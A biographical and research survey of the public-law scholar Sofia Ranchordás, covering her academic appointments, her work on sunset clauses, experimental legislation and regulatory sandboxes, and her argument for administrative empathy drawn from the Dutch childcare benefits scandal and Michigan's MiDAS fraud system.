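# The career and research of Sofia Ranchordás, from experimental legislation to the digital state

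## Education and academic appointments

Sofia Ranchordás is a Portuguese scholar of public law who has spent most of her career in the Netherlands. She is full professor of administrative law at Tilburg Law School and part-time professor of public law, innovation and sustainability at Luiss Guido Carli, a university in Rome. Tilburg University's staff profile, *Sofia Ranchordás*, lists both posts. She still held them when she gave a guest lecture in Leiden on 29 January 2026, according to Leiden University's *Professor Sofia Ranchordás examines citizenship and datafication in AI governance*. No later move was found.

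Administrative law governs how public authorities make decisions and how people can challenge those decisions. If a town refuses a building permit, or a benefits office stops a payment and wants the money back, administrative law determines whether the authority had the power to do that, what it had to find out first, whether it owed the person a hearing and reasons, and who can correct a mistake. In the Netherlands, the general rules are in the General Administrative Law Act (Awb). Public law is broader and also includes constitutional law, which covers the institutions of the state and fundamental rights.

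Comparative public law compares the constitutional and administrative law of several countries. A comparatist might ask how two legal systems treat the same problem, such as a tax assessment that a computer issued without any official looking at the file, and whether one country's answer would work in the other. For about ten years, the words "European and comparative" have appeared often in Ranchordás's courses and job titles. "European" is included because national authorities spend much of their time applying EU rules, so a Dutch or Portuguese administrative lawyer needs to know more than national law.

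### Porto, Utrecht and the doctorate

The University of Groningen's *Sofia Ranchordás appointed Chair European and Comparative Public Law and Rosalind Franklin* (2017) gives the fullest account of her early years. Ranchordás was born in Porto in 1985 and graduated in law there, summa cum laude, from the Universidade Católica Portuguesa in 2008. She then moved to the Netherlands and completed a master's degree in law and economics, cum laude, at Utrecht in 2010. Law and economics studies how legal rules affect costs and incentives. Her thesis examined the trade-off between fairness and efficiency in regulating insider trading, which is buying or selling shares using information the public doesn't have. This is a classic problem in the field because some economists have argued that insider trading makes share prices more accurate, even though it looks unfair to others.

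In May 2014 she defended her doctoral dissertation, *Sunset Clauses and Experimental Legislation: Blessing or Curse for Innovation?*, on laws that expire on a set date and laws that a government first tries out on a small scale. It was a joint doctorate of Tilburg and the University of Antwerp. A biography from IE University in Spain calls it a "double doctorate", but there was one dissertation. She received the degree cum laude, the highest distinction Dutch universities give for a doctorate, which few candidates receive. Tilburg also gave her its prize for the best dissertation of 2014.

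### Tilburg, Washington, Yale and Leiden

Her first academic post was also at Tilburg. *Sofia H. Ranchordas*, a short biography from Arizona State University's College of Law dated June 2014, lists her as assistant professor of administrative law at Tilburg. She was then working on the regulation of innovation, both social and technological, beyond the usual topic of intellectual property. The University of Groningen lists the courses she taught at Tilburg from 2014 to 2016: constitutional and administrative law, comparative administrative law, and legislative studies. The IE University biography omits this job, going from her doctorate to the United States and then to her return to the Netherlands in 2016.

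After her doctorate, Ranchordás was a visiting scholar at George Washington University Law School in 2014. In October of that year she received a Niels Stensen Fellowship, a Dutch grant, to do research in the United States. From January 2015 to June 2016 she was a resident fellow of the Information Society Project, a centre at Yale Law School that studies law and new information technology. IE University describes this as a postdoctoral position. Her Tilburg teaching and the Yale fellowship overlap by about a year and a half. She probably kept the Tilburg post while the fellowship supported her abroad, though none of the biographies describes the arrangement.

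At Yale she shifted her research from temporary laws to digital platforms, particularly the sharing economy (services through which individuals rent out rooms, cars or their own labour). In 2015 and 2016 she took part in initiatives on the sharing economy by the European Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency. According to the University of Groningen, she also visited the University of International Relations in Beijing in 2016.

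In June 2016 Leiden Law School hired her as assistant professor of constitutional and administrative law. She taught Dutch administrative law there, along with a course on EU and comparative administrative law, and stayed a little over a year.

### The two steps at Groningen

The rank of her next appointment has caused some confusion. In June 2017 the University of Groningen announced that Ranchordás would take up a "Chair" in European and comparative public law on 1 October, together with a Rosalind Franklin Fellowship, part of a programme for women in science partly funded by the European Commission. In English a chair usually means a full professorship, but IE University lists her as an associate professor from September 2017 to December 2020 and as a full professor only after that.

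The lower rank is almost certainly correct. The web address of Groningen's 2017 announcement contains the Dutch title *adjunct hoogleraar*, literally "adjunct professor", and the university would have had no reason to make her a full professor in 2020 if she had already been one. The Penn Program on Regulation's *PPR Welcomes Visiting Scholar Sofia Ranchordás* (2024) has the same order of ranks, but it adds little confirmation because its wording is so close to IE University's that both are probably based on the same curriculum vitae.

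According to both biographies, the associate professorship also came with *ius promovendi*. This is the right to officially supervise a doctorate, which Dutch universities traditionally kept for full professors, and it may explain the word "chair" in the English headline.

Three years later, on 30 November 2020, the University of Groningen announced two new professors in its law faculty, Ranchordás and the environmental lawyer Hanna Tolsma. Both appointments came from a fund that the rector, Cisca Wijmenga, had announced that March to create 15 chairs for women across the university's 11 faculties. The chairs are named after Aletta Jacobs, the physician and women's suffrage campaigner who studied at Groningen in the 1870s. Ranchordás kept her field, European and comparative public law, and IE University dates her new rank from December 2020.

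In 2017 the University of Groningen described Ranchordás as a specialist in the sharing economy and in online ratings and reputation. In the university's later notice, *Hanna Tolsma and Sofia Ranchordás appointed as professors via Aletta Jacobs Chairs*, she said that she would concentrate in the coming years on digital exclusion and on how the digitisation of government affects vulnerable citizens. By then she was also editor-in-chief of the *Review of European Administrative Law* and had co-founded the European Law & Tech Network.

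### Rome and the return to Tilburg

Ranchordás's part-time professorship at Luiss followed earlier visits. She led a seminar at its law school in May 2019, according to Luiss' *Research Seminar "Future-Proofing Law in the Digital Age" by Sofia Ranchordás* (2020), and was a visiting professor there by the time of her Aletta Jacobs appointment. Tilburg University's register of her outside activities dates her teaching and research at Luiss from 1 September 2021 and gives no end date. She therefore took the post while she was at Groningen, and she kept it when she moved to another Dutch university. Her courses in Rome include regulatory innovation and regulatory policy, according to the Penn Program on Regulation.

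It is less clear exactly when she moved from Groningen to Tilburg. On 1 July 2022 Groningen announced that she had won a Vidi, a five-year personal grant from the Dutch Research Council, for work on vulnerability in digital government. The announcement, University of Groningen's *Vidi grant for reseach into vulnerability in the digital administrative state* (2022), describes her as a full professor at Groningen. By April 2023 a biography from Luiss in Rome, *Sofia Ranchordas*, listed her as full professor of administrative law at Tilburg, so she took up the Tilburg chair between those dates.

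Lund University's *New visiting professor to lead social science AI project*, which announced a Swedish grant for related research, already gives her Tilburg title. Luiss dates the award of that grant to 2022, which suggests that she moved in the earlier part of that interval. This is not enough to date the move to 2022, though, because universities sometimes publicise a grant months after the award, and an incoming professor may use a new title before starting the job.

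Her inaugural address doesn't show exactly when she took up the chair either. She gave it at least a year after she started, on 26 April 2024 according to Tilburg University's notice *Digital government is blind to millions of 'non-average' citizens*. Such a delay is common in the Netherlands, where the address is a public ceremony and doesn't mark the start of the job. The same notice mentions an earlier press release on her appointment but gives no date for it.

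Some online profiles do not reflect her move to Tilburg. IE University's profile lists her at Groningen "since December 2020", with no end date and no mention of Tilburg. Virginia Tech's *Sofia Ranchordas* lists professorships at both Groningen and Luiss, a combination that was correct for 2021 and most or all of 2022 but is now out of date. The Tilburg profile is more reliable for her current posts, although its text dates from about 2024 and it doesn't say when the chair began either.

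### Visiting and affiliated positions

Ranchordás has also held many visiting posts. The longest is at Lund University in Sweden, where she is visiting professor in the sociology of law. Tilburg University dates the position 2023 to 2028 and links it to a research project on the automation of the welfare state that she leads jointly with Swedish colleagues. The Penn Program on Regulation lists her at Lund since 2022. The start dates most likely differ because Penn's refers to the grant, which was awarded in 2022, and Tilburg's to the project, which Lund University lists as running from September 2023 to August 2028.

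It is unclear how much time Ranchordás spends on her work at Lund. Tilburg's register of outside activities lists only one Lund activity, the supervision of a doctoral student from July 2023 to June 2028, which suggests a limited commitment next to her Tilburg chair. Her ties with Swedish research will outlast the visiting professorship, because Lund University also lists her as a researcher, not a leader, in a second project, "The AI Welfare State", which runs from September 2025 to August 2030.

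Her American visits were much shorter. She was a short-term visiting professor at the University of Virginia's law school in 2023. In 2024 she was Bok Visiting International Professor at the University of Pennsylvania's law school, where she taught a course on how the EU regulates the largest technology companies and planned further lectures on the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act and on regulation and gender equity. During that visit she was also a visiting scholar and research affiliate of the university's Penn Program on Regulation.

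Her connection with Yale is even looser. Her resident fellowship ended in 2016, and since then she has been an affiliated fellow of the Information Society Project, a Yale centre, which is not a faculty position.

In 2021 she was also a visiting professor at the Université Côte d'Azur in France and at the Universidade Nova de Lisboa. Virginia Tech lists other visiting positions from her Groningen years at the Católica Global School of Law in Lisbon, the Brussels School of Competition, where she taught a course on AI and law, and IDP in Brasília. It also lists a research visit to the University of Lisbon.

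### Fellowships, journals and advice to governments

Besides the Niels Stensen Fellowship and the two large grants of 2022, her biographies list support from the American Knight Foundation, the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, the Independent Social Research Foundation, the Norwegian Research Council and the Dutch Research Council's Smart Governance programme. They give no dates or amounts for these awards. After her move to Tilburg, the journal *Technology and Regulation* announced in *New editorial board member* that she had joined its editorial board.

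The public record of her work for governments is thin. Tilburg University states on her profile that she has advised several governmental bodies, including the European Commission, the Dutch ministries of the interior and of infrastructure, and the RLI, an independent council that advises the Dutch government on the environment and infrastructure. The profile gives no dates or subjects for this work, but Groningen wrote in 2020 that she had advised the Dutch government and the Commission on regulating new technology. Neither university mentions which reports or bills her advice contributed to, so their pages don't show whether it changed anything.

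## Experimental laws, sunset clauses and regulatory sandboxes

People expect law to be stable, and most statutes have no end date. A company that builds a factory needs some confidence that the rules will still hold in five years. But a legislature that writes rules for a new technology often has to guess what the technology will do, and a rule based on a bad guess can stay in force long after the mistake is noticed. In her doctorate, *Sunset Clauses and Experimental Legislation* (2014), Ranchordás asked whether two kinds of temporary law could ease this conflict. Part of it went into her book *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (December 2014), which compares Germany, the Netherlands and the United States.

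### Two kinds of temporary law

A sunset clause makes a law, or part of it, expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. For example, a parliament might allow the police to use a new type of camera until 31 December 2030. The clause shifts the burden of making the case from those who want to abolish the rule, as with an ordinary statute, to those who want to keep it. Sylvia Veit (2015), in *Evidenzbasierte Gesetzgebung*, a German review of the book, regards this shift as the core of the instrument.

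Experimental legislation sets temporary rules for a limited area or group so that the government can test them before wider use. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Ranchordás and Vinci, 2024) describes a 1998 Italian trial of a minimum income for people at risk of social exclusion. The trial offered up to 500,000 lire a month and ran for two years in only certain parts of the country.

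Experimental laws and laws with sunset clauses both end on a known date, but legislators expect different things to happen then. A sunset clause suits a problem that may go away, and ideally the law is no longer needed when it expires. An experiment is supposed to lead to a permanent rule, though perhaps not the one the government tested. A law with a sunset clause can also apply to the whole country from the first day, which leaves nobody outside it for comparison.

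Temporary laws have political uses too. Opponents of a bill may let it pass if they know that the old rules will return unless parliament votes again. That makes compromise easier, but it also lets politicians call a law an "experiment" just to get it passed.

Yet legislatures in all three countries seldom used either instrument systematically. In the book, Ranchordás blamed this partly on politics and partly on the lack of a clear legal framework. If lawyers cannot tell when an experiment is lawful, they will advise against it.

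### The legal tests

An authority may only act within the powers that the law gives it, so suspending a rule for some people normally requires a statutory provision that allows this, called an experimental clause. In the book, Ranchordás held that the legislature must itself decide the experiment's aims, main content, extent, duration and evaluation criteria. Otherwise parliament would be giving ministers a general power to set its laws aside. The French constitution has contained rules of this kind since 2003. Ranchordás (2021) writes in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*, however, that a regulator needs no separate clause if its existing powers already let it apply a law in different ways.

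Legal certainty is the more common objection. Citizens should be able to find out what the law requires of them, and the Dutch Council of State, which advises the government on bills, has often worried that experiments make this harder. Ranchordás replied that permanent laws offer less security than they seem to, because parliament can amend them at any time. She argued that people need to know their rights and duties in a concrete situation, and that if a temporary law makes these clear, the certainty it gives "should be 'certain enough'". In her 2015 article *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations*, she went further, arguing that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary for the law to keep up with society and so become more certain in the long run.

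This answer works better for a driver, who needs to know today's speed limit, than for an investor in a plant with a working life of 20 years, who also needs to know what happens when the rule lapses after three. A clear expiry date doesn't settle that. Ranchordás and Vinci later acknowledged research suggesting that rigid legal systems may be preferable in the early stages of a technology, when investors need commitment.

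Equal treatment is harder to reconcile with experiments, since an experiment deliberately applies different rules to people in similar situations. Courts have accepted this within limits. In *Arcelor*, a 2008 case before the EU's Court of Justice, Advocate General Maduro treated some inequality as inherent in any experiment, and the French Constitutional Council had set conditions for it in 1993. According to Ranchordás, the test is that the law must be clearly experimental, its terms must be well defined, and the difference in treatment must be necessary for the experiment.

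That difference must also be proportionate, meaning that the expected benefits must justify the burden on those the law treats less favourably. Much of her later criticism of bad experiments depends on this requirement.

### The reviews

Yaniv Roznai, who reviewed the book in the *American Journal of Comparative Law*, called it "a superb publication and a wonderful contribution to the literature". The quotation comes from *Book Review of Sofia Ranchordas' scholarship* (2016), a news item in which Leiden University, her employer at the time, reproduced his closing remarks. It doesn't show whether he had any reservations.

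Veit was more critical. She recommended the book as a readable introduction, found its coverage of the legal literature nearly complete and thought it showed impressively that temporary laws are compatible with fundamental legal principles. But she objected to how it answered its main question, why these laws are rarely used. The part on political reasons is short and relies on other people's research, using cases as illustrations without analysing them systematically. She therefore thought the conclusion that both politics and an unclear legal framework are to blame added little new knowledge.

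She also found gaps in the book's coverage of Germany. It says little or nothing about the rules that already required federal ministries to consider time limits for new laws, or about the body that checked whether they did. It mentions that the state of Brandenburg allowed municipalities to depart from certain standards, but not what happened when they did.

This is a fair criticism of a book about laws whose main purpose is to produce evidence. But it doesn't damage the legal argument, because Veit's doubts are about why parliaments pass so few temporary laws, which is a separate question from whether such laws can be constitutional.

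### Uber, Airbnb and the timing of regulation

At Yale in 2015, Ranchordás applied these ideas to the sharing economy. Uber and Airbnb had entered markets with detailed rules for taxis and hotels, and the debate over how to regulate the two companies had become polarised. Some economists and lawyers thought user ratings and self-regulation could largely replace public rules. Taxi companies, hotels and many courts wanted the existing rules enforced. In December 2014, for example, a Dutch court held that Uber had to comply with the same law as other taxi services.

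In *Innovation Experimentalism in the Age of the Sharing Economy* (2015), Ranchordás argued that the debate should be about when and how the state steps in, since few scholars would want it to give up all responsibility for innovation. A city that knows little about home-sharing could adopt temporary rules for part of its territory, collect information and then revise the rules. She saw this approach in Portland in the United States and in Leeds and Manchester in England.

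In other cases she advised waiting, and for these she added a third instrument, the sunrise clause, which takes effect only after a future date and once certain conditions are met. A legislature could, for instance, publish the safety rules for driverless cars now but bring them into force when the cars are ready for sale. Manufacturers would know what to design for without having to satisfy rules written for a product that doesn't exist yet.

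Ranchordás gave her simplest explanation of the difference between sunset and sunrise clauses in *The Innovation State* (2015), a blog post for a conference at Yale. With a sunset clause, "a regulation expires unless…", and with a sunrise clause, "a regulation enters into effect if…". In the same post, she advises regulators to experiment in favour of innovation when they are unsure which rules would work best, but not when they are unsure whether a product endangers public health or safety. These two kinds of uncertainty can be hard to separate, since a city that doesn't know how to regulate unlicensed drivers may also not know how dangerous they are.

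Waiting can also make regulation harder. Ranchordás and Vinci later discussed this problem as part of the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who wrote about the social control of technology. Early on, regulators can still shape a technology but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, companies and users may depend on it so heavily that changing course is very difficult. A sunrise clause helps if the legislature can already describe the conditions that should trigger the rule. If the clause only postpones the decision until more is known, a platform may by then have millions of users who oppose any restriction.

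### Law without order

In the same blog post, Ranchordás admitted that the real world is not a laboratory but wrote that, if governments carried out and evaluated their experiments objectively, "some facts will be better than none". Her 2021 article, subtitled "Law Without Order?", is about how often governments fail to meet that condition. Her 2014 book had already described experiments that ended early or were poorly evaluated, but the article went further by treating poor methods as a possible breach of law.

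It opens with an example in which drivers on certain motorways may exceed the normal speed limit by 20 km/h at weekends for a fixed period. The government measures traffic flow and air quality there and compares the results with those from roads where the old limit still applies. Ranchordás does not develop the example, but it is useful for explaining the two kinds of validity she discusses later.

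Internal validity concerns whether the higher limit caused the change. Suppose air pollution rises by 8 per cent beside the test roads and by 6 per cent beside the other roads on the same weekends. Most of the increase beside the test roads probably came from something that affected both, such as windless weather, and the higher limit would account for only about 2 percentage points. Without the other roads for comparison, the government might have attributed the whole increase to the higher limit.

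Even this comparison can go wrong. The ministry may have picked motorways where traffic was already growing, or drivers may have switched to the faster roads, adding pollution there and reducing it elsewhere. The ministry can best avoid a biased choice by drawing lots among all suitable roads. With hundreds of roads, the two groups would probably be similar in everything except the speed limit, but with six they could still differ a lot by chance. Drawing lots would not stop drivers from switching roads, so the ministry would have to count traffic on both groups of roads.

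External validity concerns whether a result would hold under other conditions. If all the test roads are straight rural motorways, even a perfectly measured result is weak evidence about a city ring road. The government would also learn little from a weekend trial about Monday morning traffic with lorries.

Governments often ignore these problems. Ranchordás relies on a 2019 study by the French Council of State, which is France's highest administrative court and also advises its government. It reviewed two decades of French experiments and found four recurring faults in their design:

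- their objectives contradicted each other;
- it was unclear how the people and organisations concerned were to take part;
- the sample was badly constructed;
- the authorities extended the measure to everyone before they had evaluated it.

The Council also found that some "experiments" only served to support decisions the authorities had already made. Ranchordás sees a particular danger in this, because calling a political choice an experiment gives it the authority of science.

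Her Dutch examples are no better. In 2012 the Netherlands deregulated dentists' prices as an experiment, but it did so nationwide, which left no control group. It then ended the trial early under political pressure, disregarding the healthcare regulator's preliminary evaluation. Another experiment let universities treat doctoral candidates as students on scholarships, although Dutch universities normally employ them. By her account only Groningen, where she worked when she wrote the article, wanted to take part. With only one university, nobody could tell whether any change in results came from the scholarships or from something particular to Groningen. The scholarship holders also felt worse off than colleagues with employment contracts.

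The scholarship case shows why she thinks bad method can make an experiment unlawful. The law lets a government temporarily treat similar people differently because the experiment should produce useful knowledge. If the design cannot produce that knowledge, the unequal treatment has no benefit to justify it and is therefore disproportionate. Choosing a small group without giving reasons is bad sampling, and it also breaks the rules on transparency and equal treatment.

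The reasoning is persuasive, but it is more about how courts should judge experiments than how they do. Ranchordás cites no judgment that struck down an experiment for its method alone. The dentists, whose experiment was one of the worst in her article, lost in court before they complained to the national ombudsman. Judges may well hesitate to decide how large a sample should be. She proposes a general framework for designing experiments, partly to help courts, and it would give them something more definite to apply.

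The requirements in her framework are fairly modest, and she doesn't expect laws to meet the standard of clinical trials. The government should state in advance what it is testing and how it will judge the result, compare similar groups over the same period, assign the measure at random where it can, and plan data collection before the start.

### Regulatory sandboxes and the risk of capture

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a regulator lets selected firms test a new product under supervision, with relaxed rules or tailored guidance. The best-known model is the sandbox that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) launched in 2016. Philipsen, Stamhuis and de Jong describe how it works in *Legal enclaves as a test environment for innovative products* (2021). The firm still needs authorisation, but the FCA adapts the application process to the test and provides individual guidance.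 The FCA can waive or modify its own rules if it finds them "unduly burdensome", but it cannot do this with national or international law. Otherwise, it can promise in writing not to take enforcement action. The promise doesn't cover unfair treatment of customers, and the firm remains liable if something goes wrong.

An experimental law uses a statutory basis to change the rules for part of the population. A sandbox is usually a policy on how to enforce existing rules against a few firms, and its legal basis is often just the regulator's general powers. Some sandboxes relax nothing, such as the one Norway's data protection authority runs to help AI developers comply with privacy law.

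Sandboxes are weak as experiments because they include few firms. Regulators choose participants for their promising products, so the group is not representative, and they may treat each firm differently. The French financial regulator has also objected that sandboxes are unequal, since an innovative firm outside the sandbox must obey all the rules while a selected competitor with a comparable service does not. Hilary Allen's *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) reviewed ten years of such schemes and found little evidence on whether they are good policy. That evidence suggests that they benefit the participating firms, but it doesn't show whether they improve regulation more widely or whether the resulting innovations do any good.

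Ranchordás and Valeria Vinci, a doctoral candidate at Luiss, also studied the risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry influences its regulator at the expense of the public. Their main case is Sperimentazione Italia, created by Italy in 2020. They describe it as Europe's first general-purpose sandbox. Companies, universities and research centres can apply to test almost any kind of innovation outside a few excluded fields, such as finance, elections and national security. Applicants must list the rules that prevent the test and explain why those rules should not apply. If the test goes well, the authorities can propose changing the rules permanently.

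This means officials hear at length from firms about the costs of a rule, and much less from the people it protects. Outsiders also couldn't easily check the outcome. When Ranchordás and Vinci wrote, Italy had admitted two projects (driverless buses on about 5 km of road in Turin and delivery robots in part of Milan) but had not published the documents authorising them.

They don't claim that anyone had captured the Italian authorities, and two projects would be very little evidence. They distinguish strong capture, which defeats the public purpose of a rule, from weak capture, in which firms gain some influence but the rule may still serve the public. Regulators have to talk to firms, after all, and many sandbox participants are start-ups with little power. They recommend that regulators publish evaluations, give reasons for each exemption, keep tests short and admit varied groups of firms.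 Publication is the most useful of these because it lets competitors and consumers see who received what, but it may also deter firms that want to protect their business secrets.

### Sandboxes under the EU AI Act

Ranchordás has also written about regulation more broadly. With Karen Yeung she wrote the second edition of the textbook *An Introduction to Law and Regulation* (2024). In *Regulation and NLP* (2023), she and four co-authors argued that researchers who work on language models should draw on the study of regulation.

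Her work on sandboxes became more directly relevant to AI when the European Commission included sandboxes in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act. She noted that the proposal gave them an explicit legal basis, which most earlier ones had lacked. She and Vinci found the draft unclear about whether AI sandboxes were meant to test rules or mainly to help firms comply with them. They also warned that different national designs could fragment the European market.

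The final Act required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox in operation by 2 August 2026. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026), citing the European Parliament's research service, reports that only Spain had a working one in August 2025. Five countries were setting one up, four had announced that they would, and sixteen had communicated no plans. These figures add up to 26 of the 27 member states. Spain's sandbox has hosted 12 high-risk AI systems.

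The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amends the Act, has since given member states an extra year, until 2 August 2027, to meet this duty. It also allows the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, to set up an EU-wide sandbox that gives priority to start-ups and other smaller companies, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The Commission originally proposed opening this sandbox in 2028, according to CMS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (January 2026).

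The EU has begun to address the lack of a common design for sandboxes. On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed a recommendation on regulatory sandboxes of all kinds, which Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Member states agreed on common principles on 4 December, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The text sets out minimum elements for a shared framework and recommends keeping the administrative burden low for both firms and authorities. That could make it harder to get the detailed evaluations Ranchordás wants. The recommendation is also not binding, so governments can still design their sandboxes very differently.

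## Empathy in automated government

From about 2020, Ranchordás also studied what happens when government itself adopts new technology. Authorities in Europe and the United States had moved many forms and notices online, and some let software decide individual cases. She first asked who is excluded from this digital state, in which people deal with government mainly through online platforms, data and automated systems.

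In a handbook chapter, *Connected but still excluded?* (2022), Ranchordás argued that even people with an internet connection can be digitally excluded. A pensioner who sends photographs to her grandchildren every day may still be unable to claim a benefit through a government portal. According to the chapter, digital inequality denies vulnerable citizens their rights in two ways. Fraud-detection systems may give them a worse score because of their ethnicity or poverty, and they often lack the time, information and skills to deal with digital government. The two problems make each other worse, since people wrongly marked as suspect are often the least able to contest it.

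The chapter came out in May 2022, a few months after a longer article that drew on it. In *Empathy in the Digital Administrative State* (2022), published in the *Duke Law Journal* while she held her chair at Groningen, Ranchordás argued that automation is removing empathy, which administrative law had always relied on but not protected.

### The argument

People make mistakes on government forms because the language is difficult and the deadlines are short, and someone who has just lost a job or a partner is more likely to get something wrong. An official handling the file could sometimes overlook a first mistake or accept a document a few days late, but software applies the rule whatever the reason for the mistake. Governments mostly design automated decision-making to treat every case alike because this is cheaper and more consistent.

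People who struggle most with digital bureaucracy lose the most from this. Ranchordás defines vulnerability broadly to include blindness, low literacy, extreme poverty and a death in the family. Almost anyone can be vulnerable for a few months. Vulnerable people make more mistakes, miss more deadlines and sometimes never apply for money they are entitled to. She writes that governments underestimate how many people are vulnerable because they tend to count only those with proven disabilities. Governments also design services for independent adults who cope easily with new systems. She later broadened this point, arguing that the law assumes an average citizen.

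Ranchordás assumes that officials were reasonably forgiving before automation, and this is the least certain step in her argument. She cites research on empathy in public service but doesn't show how often officials excused mistakes, and she accepts that they can be inflexible. If they seldom excused mistakes, automation has removed less empathy than she suggests.

Diane Ring, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in September 2022, gave another reason to think the loss is real. She and Shu-Yi Oei had argued in earlier work that new data and technology make everyone's mistakes more visible to the authorities, and that the most vulnerable people face the greatest risk of exposure. Part of the old leniency may therefore have come from officials not noticing small mistakes.

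### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Since 2005, Dutch parents have been able to claim an allowance towards childcare costs. For years, the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of them of fraud. Until 2019, it stopped parents' payments and made them repay everything they had received, sometimes over very small mistakes, according to *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), a Dutch News article on a parliamentary inquiry's report. Marriages broke up, people lost their homes, and social workers took more than 1,600 children away from their families. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

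Ranchordás writes that algorithms mislabelled 26,000 families as fraudsters. Software was only part of the cause, and her own footnotes contain much of the evidence for the other causes. They quote an earlier parliamentary inquiry, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), which found that politicians' wish to prevent fraud had produced legislation with little or no room for individual circumstances. One section required parents who had received benefits without being entitled to them to repay the whole amount. The inquiry also blamed the administrative courts, which for years upheld a "ruthless application" of the legislation that went beyond what it prescribed.

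The tax office used a risk-classification model to help select people for checks. The inquiry found that the model had used applicants' nationality in a discriminatory way from at least March 2016 to October 2018. More than half of the affected families had an immigrant background.

The law, and the way officials and judges read it, explains the size of the debts, and the model helps explain who owed them. If the tax office had drawn names by lot, it would have checked other parents, but a missing signature could still have cost them the whole allowance. With a lenient law and the same model, inspectors would still have checked immigrant families too often, but a parent who had received €200 too much would have owed €200.

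Compensation is still under way. By 31 December 2025, 69,577 parents had applied and the authorities had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Dutch finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). They had made 43,301 payments of at least €30,000, the legal minimum for a victim, and the average award was about €40,400. Almost all applicants now have an outcome, but many dispute it. The authorities had dealt with 11,200 of the 19,903 formal objections.

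Parents with larger losses can claim additional damages, but these claims are processed slowly. One body that handles them completes about 300 a month and needs to complete at least 675 a month for every eligible parent to have an offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Two district courts were still imposing penalty payments on the benefits agency in August 2026, according to Nieuws.nl's *Tweede rechtbank gaat door met dwangsommen in toeslagenzaken* (2026).

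The children's claims are at an earlier stage. On 25 November 2026 the district court in The Hague held the state liable for the damage one victim's children had suffered, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. The court found that the state could have foreseen that years of demands for repayment would harm them, van Arendonk (2026) reports in *Rechter oordeelt*. The interim judgment covers one family, so it doesn't settle what the state owes other children. Members of parliament from three parties asked the responsible minister about it on 3 December.

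### MiDAS in Michigan

In the American case, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) looked for fraud in unemployment benefit claims and could find a person guilty without any official reading the file. Between October 2013 and September 2015 it decided 40,195 cases this way, and 85 per cent of the decisions were wrong, according to a study that Ranchordás cites. That is about 34,000 errors, which matches the number of false accusations she reports. She also gives an error rate of 93 per cent, from a 2017 press report. Both rates apply only to MiDAS's findings of fraud, not to all unemployment claims.

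The system worked with incomplete data and didn't distinguish fraud from an honest mistake. It sent claimants multiple-choice questionnaires that didn't explain why they were under suspicion, and the wording could lead them to admit fraud by accident. Many notices went to old addresses or to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. By the time claimants found out, the 30-day appeal period had often passed. The agency's helpline left more than 90 per cent of calls unanswered.

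Even when an official took part, 44 per cent of the fraud findings were wrong, which Ranchordás attributes to staff trusting the system. The lower error rate suggests that human checks prevented some mistakes, but it is unclear how many, since officials may have handled different kinds of cases from the ones MiDAS decided alone.

Michigan's policies made each mistake far more expensive. The penalty for fraud was 400 per cent of the alleged overpayment, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds. It had also used MiDAS to eliminate more than 400 jobs, which left fewer people to notice mistakes. Milder penalties would have reduced the harm, but about 34,000 people would still have been falsely accused of fraud. In the Netherlands, by contrast, better software would have left the harsh repayment rule in place.

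Ranchordás credits activists, lawyers and courts with limiting the lasting effects of MiDAS, whereas parents who went to court in the Dutch scandal got little help from the judges.

### One claimant, two stages

As a remedy, Ranchordás proposes administrative empathy, a duty of public authorities to gather multiple perspectives on citizens' needs and to keep contact with citizens meaningful and inclusive. The duty applies both before and after a decision.

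A cleaner claiming a housing allowance of €300 a month might mistype her monthly income as €1,450 instead of €1,540. This makes her allowance €15 a month too high, or €180 of the €3,600 she receives over a year. The software compares her figure with her employer's, marks the claim as suspect and posts a notice in her online inbox. She doesn't see it because her son is in hospital. The deadline passes and the authority demands the full €3,600 back.

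At the first stage, before a citizen opens the form, an empathetic authority would ask whether it should automate the decision at all. It would count discrimination and other harm to people among the drawbacks. Ranchordás thinks policies on poverty need a "fundamentally human approach with minimal automation".

If the authority went ahead, it would design the service for people like the cleaner. Estonian law forbids institutions from asking for information already stored in a database connected to the main e-government system. Under such a rule, she might never have had to enter her income. France has a website that lists common mistakes and gives checklists in simple language, though Ranchordás concedes that it reaches only people who are online and can find it.

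The first stage also includes a right to meaningful contact with government, though not a right to speak to an official about everything. When a decision could change someone's life, Ranchordás wants more than an automated email, and she suggests better helplines and proper offline alternatives. The cleaner might get a phone call before the authority stopped her allowance, and the call would probably reveal the mix-up within minutes.

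Estonia is a slightly awkward model for an article about what automation takes away, because all its government services are digital and it helps people avoid mistakes by automating more. Louisiana did something similar when it used food assistance records to enrol thousands of people in Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, without a separate application. Governments can use their data to find people they ought to be paying, as well as to search for fraud as MiDAS did.

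The second stage begins once the decision has gone wrong. The authority would have to find out why the cleaner didn't respond and whether she could reasonably have acted differently. Severe illness, extreme poverty or another serious personal difficulty could justify forgiveness, provided she had acted in good faith. The authority could then excuse the missed deadline, give her more time to find evidence or hold another hearing. It could also reverse the burden of proof, so that it had to prove the software's finding was correct. Courts could do the same on appeal, but under stricter conditions.

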